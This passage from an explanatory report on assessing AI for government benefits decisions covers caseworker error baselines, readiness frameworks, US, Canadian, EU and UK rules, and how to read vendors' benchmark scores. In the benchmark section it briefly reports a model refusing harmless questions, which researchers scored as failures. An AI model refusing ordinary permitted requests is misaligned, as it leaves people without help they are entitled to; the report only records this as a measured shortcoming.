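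### How often officials are wrong

Without a baseline, an agency is likely to compare the AI with perfection or with an overly generous guess about its own staff's accuracy. Published figures show that officials make many mistakes. They also show that a figure can easily measure something other than the task.

For example, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the food-assistance programme SNAP in fiscal year 2025. Overpayments were 9.28% of benefit dollars and underpayments were 1.33%. The rate excludes wrongful refusals, so a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero, as the Food Research and Action Center, an anti-hunger organisation, notes (FRAC, 2026). From October 2027, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. A state that judged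 an AI system only by this rate could therefore buy one that refuses too many people.

A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers households that lose or are refused assistance. It was 44.5% in fiscal year 2023, but that includes cases where the decision was right and the notice was late or unclear. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

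Even specialists misread this measure. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, and FRAC takes a state rate above 50% to mean that the state wrongly turned away more than half of eligible people. An agency that used 44% as its baseline could approve a system that makes more than twice as many wrong refusals as its staff do.

The 17% is probably too low in one respect. *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, from the research organisation the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), summarises a study of about a decade of one state's records, which found that the state denied 35% of new applications for procedural reasons, meaning that the family didn't complete the process. FRAC points out that applicants who can't reach a caseworker for their interview count as properly denied, so the error rate leaves out any who were eligible.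 Training or testing an AI on those records would repeat the omission.

Unemployment insurance has a better method for measuring errors. The Department of Labor draws random samples of denials in every state, at least 150 a year for each of three types, and reinvestigates them with new interviews. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper. For denials based on insufficient earnings, the 2023 rate was 11.26% nationally, 25.58% in California and 34.81% in Georgia.

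A sample of 150 cases can only estimate a true rate of about 11% to within roughly five percentage points. For payments, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments at 12.65% of spending in 2025 and underpayments at 0.50%.

The Department of Labor warns that comparing states' payment accuracy may be misleading, because no two states have identical rules. For the same reason, an agency shouldn't compare a vendor's results from another state with its own staff's results.

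Officials also disagree with one another. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another. Maestas, Mullen and Strand estimated in 2013 that, for about 23% of applicants for US disability insurance, the outcome depended on which examiner received the file. These studies are old, but no later technology has removed such differences in human judgement. The baseline should therefore record the spread between officials as well as their average. A system with the same average error rate as staff might be fairer if it treated similar applicants alike, as long as it wasn't consistently wrong about one group.

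### The benefits agency's baseline

The invented agency can copy the unemployment method. Suppose it draws 2,000 of last year's applications at random, approvals as well as refusals, and has experienced staff investigate each one again without seeing the original decision. They find that about 1,400 of the applicants were eligible and that caseworkers had refused 56 of them, or 4%. Of the 600 ineligible applicants, caseworkers had approved 36, or 6%. Over a full year, this gives:

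| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 67,200 | 2,800 | 70,000 |
| Ineligible | 1,800 | 28,200 | 30,000 |
| Total | 69,000 | 31,000 | 100,000 |

Caseworkers make 4,600 wrong decisions a year, so they are right 95.4% of the time. Accuracy alone is a poor target for an AI system, because a system could match the caseworkers' rate by wrongly refusing 4,600 eligible applicants and approving no ineligible ones. That would leave 1,800 more eligible households without assistance each year than now.

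The same 2,800 wrongful refusals are 4% of eligible applicants but 9% of all refusals (2,800 out of 31,000). The 9% can be compared with the 17% for SNAP and the 9% to 19% for unemployment insurance, because those are also shares of refusals. If a vendor reports that 5% of its system's refusals are wrong and the agency compares this with its own 4%, the agency will wrongly conclude that the system is worse than its staff.

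The sample size also limits the precision of the estimate. With 1,400 eligible applicants in the sample, the true rate of wrongful refusal is probably between 3% and 5%, or 2,100 to 3,500 households a year. If the agency needs to detect a difference of half a percentage point between staff and AI, it will need more than 2,000 files.

The agency should also break the errors down by type of case. If half of the wrongful refusals came from the tenth of eligible applicants with irregular income, caseworkers would be wrongly refusing 20% of that group (1,400 out of 7,000) and only about 2% of everyone else. An AI system that wrongly refused 4% of each group would greatly reduce errors for the first group but nearly double them for the second.

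## Readiness frameworks and legal minimums compared

An agency that has defined its task and measured its baseline could start testing AI immediately, but most managers will look for an established procedure first. Many of these are either frameworks for scoring the readiness of a technology or an area of government work, or rules that public bodies must follow before they use AI. None includes a test of whether a particular system is good enough compared with the agency's own staff, so the agency needs to know what each one does cover.

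### Technology readiness levels

NASA engineers devised technology readiness levels in the 1970s to judge whether a new component was mature enough for a space mission. The scale now has nine levels:

1. Researchers have observed the basic principles.
2. They have worked out how someone could use them.
3. Experiments show that the critical parts can work.
4. The parts work together in a laboratory.
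5. The parts work in conditions that resemble the real ones.
6. A prototype works in conditions that resemble the real ones.
7. A prototype works in the real setting.
8. The finished system has passed its qualification tests.
9. The system has proved itself in real operations.

A project manager or a review panel assigns the level. Defence ministries and research funders adopted the scale because it is simple and applies to almost any technology.

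The technology readiness level scale suits AI less well than it suits hardware. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, compare several readiness scales and note that an AI system depends on its data and may get worse unpredictably when conditions change. Success in the laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of readiness for an AI system than for a valve. A vendor can also truthfully claim level 9 for a general-purpose model that millions of people use every day, even if nobody has ever tried it on a food-assistance application.

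*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to software that learns from data. Its levels run from 0 to 9, and a review panel must approve each step up. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the research team, who checks whether the idea is sound. By level 4 the team must show that the model works on real data from the intended use, and report measures that matter to users, such as the number of false alarms, as well as technical ones. At level 5 the researchers hand over to the people who will build the product. Lavin and colleagues want this level to be hard to pass because the organisation commits substantial money then.

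Level 6 covers product-quality code and a check on legal compliance, and level 7 covers connection to the organisation's existing systems. At level 8 the team may run the model on live data without acting on its output, and a panel representing everyone with a stake in the system reviews each requirement before deciding whether to deploy. Level 9 is use with continuous monitoring.

One of their examples shows that high accuracy is not enough to establish readiness. A system for examining brain tissue classified the five main brain cancers with more than 97% accuracy, but was only at level 4. According to its summary card, the system assumes images from exactly the same sensor as in training, requires an expert to take part, and has not been validated for other diseases. A hospital that had seen only the accuracy figure might have bought it to use with a different scanner.

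Two of the rules are useful to any agency. A system's level is the level of its least mature part, so a vendor can't use a mature model to make up for an untested connection to the agency's files. Any change to a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. An agency whose vendor replaces the model every few months would have to repeat the integration tests each time.

The main limitation is that Lavin and colleagues wrote for teams that build their own models. An agency that buys a finished product sees little of the work below level 7, and Vasquez and colleagues note that the levels depend on internal documents that outsiders rarely get. The levels also set no minimum accuracy and do not require comparing the system with the people who do the task now.

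### How broad a claim the evidence supports

A readiness level means little until somebody specifies how much the technology has to do. *AI Watch Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martinez-Plumed, Gomez Gutierrez and Hernandez-Orallo, 2020), by researchers at the European Commission, has a chart for each of many AI technologies, plotting its readiness level against its generality, meaning the breadth of what it can do. Only narrow versions of a technology could reach high levels.

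That finding is from 2020, and general-purpose assistants have since come into everyday use. The method is still useful for finding where a vendor's claim is broader than the evidence. Suppose a system has read typed pay slips from large employers for two years in another state's benefits office. It is at level 9 for that job, but it might be at level 5 for handwritten slips and level 3 for "any proof of income", which includes a letter from someone who pays in cash. A brochure that offers "level 9 income verification" applies the rating for typed slips to every kind of proof.

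Vasquez and colleagues rate a system against the full range of uses its description claims, so a system with evidence only from a narrower use gets a lower readiness level. They also cap the level if something basic is missing, such as a clear legal right to use the data. An agency can apply both rules to a brochure without technical knowledge.

Readiness levels still depend on judgement. Vasquez and colleagues describe an AI assistant that other researchers trained to assign the traditional levels. It matched the experts' level on four of eight prototypes and was one level off on three more. Vasquez and colleagues also report that human assessors are inconsistent, so an agency shouldn't treat the difference between a 6 and a 7 as precise.

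### Five gates for military AI

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a different approach for AI in combat systems. They work for the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, and they argue that a system can reach a high technology readiness level while its main risks go unexamined. A system would have to meet a minimum standard at each of five gates:

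- Alignment: its behaviour stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement. Testers try to provoke forbidden actions.
- Justified confidence: tests in varied and difficult conditions give good reason to trust it.
- Governance: somebody is accountable, the system has a way to be switched off, and there is a plan for monitoring it.
- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions it will meet. A drone trained only on summer images isn't ready for winter.
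- Human readiness: operators have trained with it and know when it is likely to be wrong.

Because each gate has its own minimum, an excellent test result can't make up for untrained operators. Vasquez and colleagues report that some commercially mature systems, at level 9 of the traditional scale, scored as low as 1 on a related framework.

The human readiness gate would probably add the most to a benefits agency's existing checks. The consultants who relied on GPT-4 and got the wrong answer would have failed it.

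Browne and Bailey acknowledge that what counts as "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement, that organisations can treat governance as box-ticking, and that operators can't train properly until the system is nearly finished. They set few numerical thresholds. A system that invents information 10% of the time would not be ready, but commanders and procurement officials would decide whether a 5% error rate is tolerable for a given mission. They would approve an urgently needed system despite a known shortfall. The proposal includes no appeals process for people the system wrongs, so a benefits agency would have to add one.

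### The World Economic Forum's map of 70 functions

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) scores areas of government work instead of technologies. It covers AI agents that carry out several steps of a process with little human intervention. The report lists 70 common government functions, from cybersecurity monitoring to budget planning. A team of experts rated each from 1 to 4 on nine criteria, and officials and other specialists reviewed the results.

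Three of the criteria measure potential, based on how far AI could automate the function, whether the function needs an agent or only simpler software, and how frequent or important the work is. Another three measure the difficulty of implementation, which depends on the data, the existing computer systems and likely resistance from staff. The last three measure risk, covering ethical harm, the consequences of errors and privacy. Each group's score is the average of its criteria. The difficulty and risk scores are then averaged to give "complexity", which is subtracted from potential.

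Document validation, for example, scores 3.33 for potential, 1.33 for difficulty and 2.00 for risk, which gives a complexity of 1.67 and a readiness of 1.67. Eligibility assessment scores 3.00, 2.67 and 3.67, which gives a complexity of 3.17 and a readiness of −0.17. Under this framework, readiness is high above 1.5, medium from 1.0 to 1.5, and low below 1.0.

Ten functions were rated high, 25 medium and 35 low. Cybersecurity monitoring ranked first, document validation 7th, benefit calculation 12th and eligibility assessment 61st. Eligibility assessment also tied for the highest risk score. The paper concludes that half of the functions combine significant potential with manageable complexity.

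The numbers are too sensitive to small changes in cutoffs and ratings to support strong conclusions. Eight functions score exactly 1.0, and counting them as low would have reduced the share rated medium or high to 39%. Benefit calculation scores exactly 1.5, and it would have moved into the high group if the experts had rated one of its risks a point lower.

The formula also gives each criterion for potential twice the weight of each criterion for difficulty or risk. If the experts rated a function one point higher on volume and two points higher on the consequences of its errors, its readiness score wouldn't change. The paper gives no reason for this weighting. It reports three averages for each function, but not the nine ratings behind them or how far the experts disagreed.

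The report's text sometimes contradicts its scores. The text places two-thirds of public-service functions in the high group, but the scores put only 3 of the 15 there and 7 in the medium group. The text also uses eligibility decisions as an example of the medium group, although eligibility assessment is near the bottom of the low group.

The Forum wrote the report with the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin and Capgemini, a consulting and technology company that sells such systems to governments. The contributors also thank experts from Salesforce, ServiceNow and Scale AI, which also have products to sell. Capgemini's *Why is agentic AI the focus of our latest GovTech collaboration?* promotes the technology to governments and cites "our report" as support.

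This doesn't make the scores wrong. People who build these systems know a lot about what goes wrong, and a report written purely to sell them would be unlikely to rank eligibility assessment 61st. The commercial interest is easier to see in the marketing. In *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, the Forum's introduction to the report, Ommundsen opens with a housing-benefit application that AI agents verify, assess and approve overnight, without any employee logging in. That approval depends on eligibility assessment, which the report advises governments not to start with.

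### The US minimum: memorandum M-25-21

A legal minimum applies whether or not the agency finds it useful. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out what federal agencies must do. Officials usually call this memorandum M-25-21. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies.

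The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" uses of AI, where the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect may be on people's rights or privacy, their access to services such as housing or credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure and other strategic assets. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding claims for critical benefits and detecting benefit fraud.

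Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. Test it before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model itself can send it questions and study the answers, or give test data to the vendor.
2. Complete an impact assessment. This covers the purpose and expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Somebody in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
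3. Monitor performance and harmful effects after deployment, including changes in the system or in how staff use it.
4. Train the people who operate it, and assess them.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by a decision timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and take it into account.

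An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the AI. But the memorandum doesn't set a pass mark. An agency could test a system, find that it wrongly refuses more people than agency staff do, record this in the assessment and have an official accept the risk.

It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The schemes in Michigan and Australia described earlier relied mainly on such rules, so these requirements might not have applied to either. The requirements bind only federal agencies, but American states run food assistance, so a state benefits office would follow them by choice.

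Agencies can lawfully avoid some or all of the practices in several ways. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has approved it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. Vought doesn't define "limited", so a pilot covering 5,000 real benefit claims over six months might qualify.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, on the grounds that following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. An agency can decide that a use on the presumed list isn't high-impact if an official explains why in writing.

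Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compares this with the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum. The requirements for testing, impact assessments, training and oversight remain. The requirements to notify people, let them opt out, and actively look for and reduce discrimination were dropped, and the pilot exemption is new. Langevin's main concern is that agencies now have more discretion but differ greatly in their ability to use it well. Some have AI safety teams, while others have a chief AI officer who also does another job.

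### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or switch the AI off. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had documented the practices for 90 high-impact uses, including help with reading breast exams, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. It listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents.

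NASA told the reporters that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but according to its own inventory, monitoring was still in development and nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI systems. The Environmental Protection Agency changed an AI records system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, so it no longer had to apply the required practices to them.

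These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails isn't a principal basis for any decision about a citizen. But the same product would be high-impact if staff used it to decide who gets a grant, and the agency that chooses the category has less work if it chooses the lower one. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that the department had classed as not high-impact.

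### Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued in 2019, grades each decision and sets safeguards to match the grade. It covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Unlike M-25-21, it covers rule-based software as well as AI, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt.

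Before a system goes live, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions about the system, the decision, the data and the planned safeguards. The score determines one of four levels:

- Level I: little or no impact, easily reversible and brief.
- Level II: moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term.
- Level III: high impact, hard to reverse and continuing.
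- Level IV: very high impact, irreversible and permanent.

Each level covers a quarter of the possible score range. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Outside experts must review systems at level II and above, and the rules on notice, explanation and senior approval get stricter at higher levels. The department must publish the assessment, test the data for bias and tell people how to challenge a decision.

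A department that scores at least 80% on the safeguards questions has its impact score reduced by 15%. This would move a system with a raw score of 55% from level III to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but this deduction lets planned safeguards remove the requirement for a human final decision, which is one of the most important safeguards. The department also fills in the form itself, and the directive sets no minimum accuracy.

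The EU's AI Act covers both private companies and public bodies. It classes AI as "high-risk" when used for certain purposes, including deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming those benefits. AI that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside this category, unless it profiles people. A pay-slip check might count as profiling because it evaluates someone's economic situation.

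The Act divides duties between a system's provider and the public body that uses it. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" degree. For benefits systems, the provider checks its own compliance. The public body must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, register its use, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor it and inform those affected, who can ask for an explanation of a decision. An agency that builds its own system on a general-purpose model may become the provider and take on both sets of duties.

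These rules are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment this year moved the start date for listed purposes such as benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The start was delayed partly because the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Until the others appear, providers have little official guidance on what "appropriate" accuracy means.

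Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mainly delayed its requirements without fixing this. The delay leaves people who apply for benefits in the meantime with less protection. EU data protection law already restricts decisions made entirely by software, but it doesn't contain most of the Act's requirements for testing and documentation.

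The United Kingdom has no single equivalent. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in 2025, sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control, choosing the right tool for the job and having the right assurance in place. It advises against leaving significant decisions to AI alone. It is guidance for project teams and does not produce a score or a decision on whether a system is ready.

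The binding rules are outside the Playbook. Central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public. Data protection law allows software to make many significant decisions, provided that people are informed and can object, involve a human and contest the result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its duty under equality law because it had not done enough to check whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force couldn't rely on the vendor alone, since the vendor had kept the details secret. The ruling comes closer than the Playbook to legally requiring evidence about a particular system.

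The table sets out all nine. In each case, the last column is something that the agency would have to supply itself.

| Framework | What it judges | Evidence it requires | Output | Who decides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's readiness levels | A technology | Demonstrations in increasingly realistic conditions | Level 1 to 9 | Project managers or review panels | Error rates on the agency's task |
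| Machine learning levels from Lavin and colleagues | A system, by its least mature part | Tests, documents and a review at each level | Level 0 to 9 | Panels that grow as the level rises | Minimum accuracy and comparison with staff |
| Readiness charts from Martinez-Plumed and colleagues | A technology at different breadths of use | Examples of what the technology can do | Chart of readiness against generality | Researchers | Any particular product |
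| Military gates from Browne and Bailey | A system and its operators | Stress tests, data checks, oversight plans and training | Result at each of five gates | Commanders and procurement officials | Most pass marks, and appeals |
| Map from the World Economic Forum | A government function | Expert ratings on nine criteria | High, medium or low readiness | Experts, then each government | The system, and differences between tasks |
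| US memorandum M-25-21 | A use of AI by a federal agency | Seven minimum practices | Continued use, or a duty to stop | Agency officials and the chief AI officer | A pass mark, and fixed-rule software |
| Canada's directive | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Questionnaire, bias tests and outside review | Impact level I to IV, with duties | The department, with senior approval at high levels | A pass mark |
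| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | An AI system for a listed purpose | Risk management, documentation, accuracy and oversight | Declaration of conformity, plus a rights assessment by public bodies | The provider, then the public body | A fixed accuracy level and comparison with staff |
| UK Playbook | An AI project | Principles for the team to follow | None | The department | Binding force |

### The benefits agency under three frameworks

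Suppose a vendor offers the invented agency a system that reads each application, calculates the applicant's income and proposes an approval or refusal for a caseworker to sign. The agency assesses the system with three frameworks: the machine learning levels, the Forum's map and M-25-21.

Under the machine learning levels, the agency rates each part of the system. The underlying model is in wide use and might be at level 9. The part that applies the rulebook has been through integration tests in another state and is at level 7. The connection to this agency's case files has only run on 200 old files in a demonstration, so it is at level 4, which puts the whole system at level 4. The agency learns how much work remains and where, but the level would be the same whether its caseworkers were wrong 1% or 20% of the time.

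The Forum's map puts the proposal under eligibility assessment, which ranks 61st, and suggests starting elsewhere. Checking pay slips looks more like document validation, which ranks 7th. The map helps the agency choose a first project but not a vendor, because every system for the same function gets the same score.

M-25-21 sets out what the agency must do before using the system. Deciding benefit claims is high-impact, and a caseworker's signature doesn't change that if the system's proposal is a principal basis for the decision. The pay-slip check may be high-impact too. If the system calculates an income above the limit and a refusal follows almost automatically, the calculation is probably a principal basis for the refusal. The pay-slip check may therefore need all seven practices, even though the Forum's map would make it an early priority.

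The three results don't conflict, because they concern how mature the system is, which work to tackle first and what the law requires. None of them settles whether the system's error rate is acceptable. Suppose the vendor finishes the connection, the system reaches level 8 and the agency completes every practice in M-25-21. Testing then shows that the system would wrongly refuse 6% of eligible applicants, compared with 4% for caseworkers. If caseworkers signed whatever it proposed, 4,200 eligible households a year would go without assistance instead of 2,800.

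The machine learning levels would block this only if the agency's requirements included a limit on wrongful refusals. M-25-21 comes closer to blocking it because the impact assessment must compare the system with the existing process. The official responsible for signing should therefore at least see the extra 1,400 households, but could still sign.

### Can a function score order the queue?

One fair objection to the Forum's map is that a single score hides large differences between tasks. The Forum describes eligibility assessment as including gathering information, verifying credentials, applying criteria, making the decision and documenting it. Drafting interview questions, as the system in Colorado's unemployment office did, is part of gathering information and has much lower stakes than making the decision, yet the map gives both tasks the same score of −0.17.

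The agency can see the difference by applying the Forum's criteria to the interview questions alone. Staff might give 3 for automation, 2 for the need for an agent and 4 for volume, which gives a potential score of 3.00. If they rate the three difficulties 2, 1 and 2 and the three risks 2, 1 and 3, complexity is 1.83 and readiness is 1.17, the same readiness score as the functions ranked 23rd to 27th.

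The paper's defence of its scores is reasonable. They are intended for prioritising and sequencing, each government is expected to adjust them, and the paper accepts that a low-scoring function may contain suitable parts. If the map only determines what an agency examines first, an inaccurate score wastes time, but the agency's own tests should still catch a bad system before it harms anyone.

The reply works only if a place in the queue never replaces a test, and even then delay does harm. If better interview questions prevented a tenth of the agency's 2,800 wrongful refusals, each year of waiting would leave another 280 eligible households without assistance. Rating tasks instead of functions would avoid much of this harm, and a few experienced caseworkers could do it for one programme in an afternoon.

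The greater danger is in the high-readiness group. The Forum's diagram labels this group "deploy", which a manager under pressure could easily take as a final judgment. Second on the list is "public information and guidance provision", which New York's MyCity chatbot did badly.

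## Reading benchmark scores and vendors' claims

Vendors usually quote a benchmark score to show that their system is accurate. Suppose a vendor's brochure for the invented benefits agency includes the claim that a system "scores 94% on benefits eligibility". Even if the claim is true, the agency may learn little from it about how the system would decide its own cases.

### What a score is a claim about

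A benchmark score measures how one version of a model, run in a particular way, performed on a specific set of test items under a given scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the score a great deal.

In the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, scores depended on the model version, the amount of reasoning and the scoring rule. On their strictest score, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%, so a brochure that says only "Claude Fable" leaves out important information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% with little reasoning and 67.6% with the maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions, which the researchers counted as failures, and it scored 63.0%. If they had counted refusals and cut-off answers as correct, it would have scored 67.4%.

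The test items matter because they don't include the agency's applicants. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that wider set. When NIST analysed the results of 22 models, some pairs differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

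If the test in the brochure had 500 questions, a score of 94% would mean the system's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 92% and 96%. A competitor that scored 92% might be just as good. This range allows only for luck in which questions the test included, not for the possibility that they are the wrong kind of question.

### Whether the test measures the right ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can measure directly.

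Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The claimed ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems, and the scoring rule is whether the final answer matches the key. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but want more justification before its score is treated as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

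The brochure's claim could be misleading in the same way. If the questions are about facts such as the income limit for a household of four, the test measures only knowledge of the rules. A caseworker also has to work out which rule applies when one pay slip is missing and another is from a job that ended last month.

One way to check construct validity is to compare tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give scores that broadly agree, and that those scores should be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. If a system did very well on one benefits test and badly on another, at least one of the tests would be measuring something else. If scores on a benefits test always rose and fell with scores on general trivia, the test would probably measure little that is specific to benefits.

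Many benchmarks have weak construct validity. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and newer benchmarks may be better.

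A good score on a reused exam may not carry over to real pay slips, which are full of awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score wouldn't predict performance on awkward ones.

### What public bodies need from a benchmark

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked what a benchmark for AI agents would need before a public body could rely on it. They started from seven established theories about public administration and automation, including work on how much discretion front-line officials have and how computers take it over. Each theory had to be widely cited, relevant to AI in government and distinct from the others. The paper counts six criteria, but the screening reports on five:

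- Process-based: the benchmark tests meaningful subtasks, and later ones depend on the results of earlier ones.
- Realistic: it uses real tasks and real data.
- Specific to the public sector: it tests work that government does, or work under the same requirements.
- Cost: it reports what the system costs to run.
- Fairness: it reports whether results differ between groups of people.

The criteria reflect past failures. For example, studies of Michigan's MiDAS system often find that too much attention went to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

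The researchers searched a large preprint archive and the main machine learning conferences for papers about benchmarks for language-model agents. They screened 1,304 papers, using a language model to label each one against the criteria. No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 77.6% reported neither cost nor fairness, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector. They covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits.

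To check the labels, the researchers divided 54 papers among themselves so that two people read each one. They then refined the definitions and the model's instructions over three rounds. They measured agreement on a scale where 100% is perfect and zero is what chance would produce. The model's agreement with people was 79.3% on whether a benchmark was specific to the public sector, 57.7% on realism and 29.2% on whether it was process-based. People didn't always agree with each other either, scoring 47.8% on fairness.

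This process validated the labels but not the criteria themselves, which rest on theory. Nobody has yet shown that benchmarks that meet more of the criteria better predict how a system will perform in a government office.

The screening could also have missed suitable benchmarks. The search would not have found a test that a government laboratory published only on its own website. The model's instructions excluded healthcare from public-sector work, which would rule out a test on screening scans from public hospitals. The researchers argue that their conclusion is safe because the people were generally stricter than the model. That is true for process and realism, but the model was stricter on the other two criteria where the gap was noticeable. It labelled 15.2% of the checked papers as specific to the public sector and 6.1% as reporting cost, while the people labelled 23.5% and 8.1%.

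Even so, the main finding is probably right for the papers searched. The model found only one that reported both cost and fairness, so another paper could have met all the criteria only if the model had missed at least one of those measures in it.

A benchmark that fails some criteria can still be useful. Rystrøm and colleagues treat the criteria as a measure of how strong the evidence is. Their example is a test of whether models can follow a prescribed format, which is informative for government even though it isn't about government. The agency can also fill some gaps itself by measuring running costs and comparing error rates across groups in its own cases, but it can't make an artificial question realistic.

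### Capability, reliability and long tasks

Most published scores measure capability more than reliability. On the easy questions, the five best models' scores fell from about 97% to 86%, a small drop compared with the weakest model's. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 68.7% of the time on a single try and scored 18.6% on the strictest measure. It would succeed 98.8% of the time if it needed only one correct answer in sixteen tries at a family of questions. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these three figures.

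Models with similar single-try scores can differ widely in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) but by 29.4 points on the strictest score (63.0% against 92.4%).

Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. An agency can plan only around consistent failures, and an average score doesn't separate them from random ones. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on questions about simple tables and about whether an argument was valid, but they were more consistent from one try to the next on the table questions.

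Reliability matters even more when a task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 67% chance of getting 20 steps right in a row (0.98 to the twentieth power). A system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of eight successes in a row (0.9 to the eighth power).

These calculations assume independence, meaning that success or failure on one attempt doesn't change the chances on the next. That is reasonable for eight applications drawn at random, where the chance of getting all eight right is 43%. If the agency runs the same application eight times, the chance that all eight runs succeed could be anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if the system has the same 90% chance of success on every application, and 90% if it always succeeds on 90% of applications and always fails on the other 10%.

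The 20-step calculation also assumes that every step matters and that the system never corrects a mistake. If the system fixes half of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from 67% to 82%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, that chance rises to 96%. A caseworker who checks the work partway through can have the same effect.

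How well agents recover probably depends on the type of error. Rabanser and colleagues introduced technical faults, such as failed connections to other software, and most models coped well. They had more trouble when the researchers only reworded the instructions. A failed connection usually produces an error message, but a misread income figure doesn't, so the agent may use the wrong figure in every later step.

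The arithmetic is still a useful check on a vendor's brochure. The invented agency's caseworkers decide 95.4% of applications correctly. "98% accuracy per step" sounds better, but a system that needs 20 correct steps and never fixes its mistakes would have to get about 99.8% of them right to match the caseworkers. The agency should ask for the success rate on the whole task, because a good system and a very bad one could have the same accuracy per step.

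### Why a score can be too high

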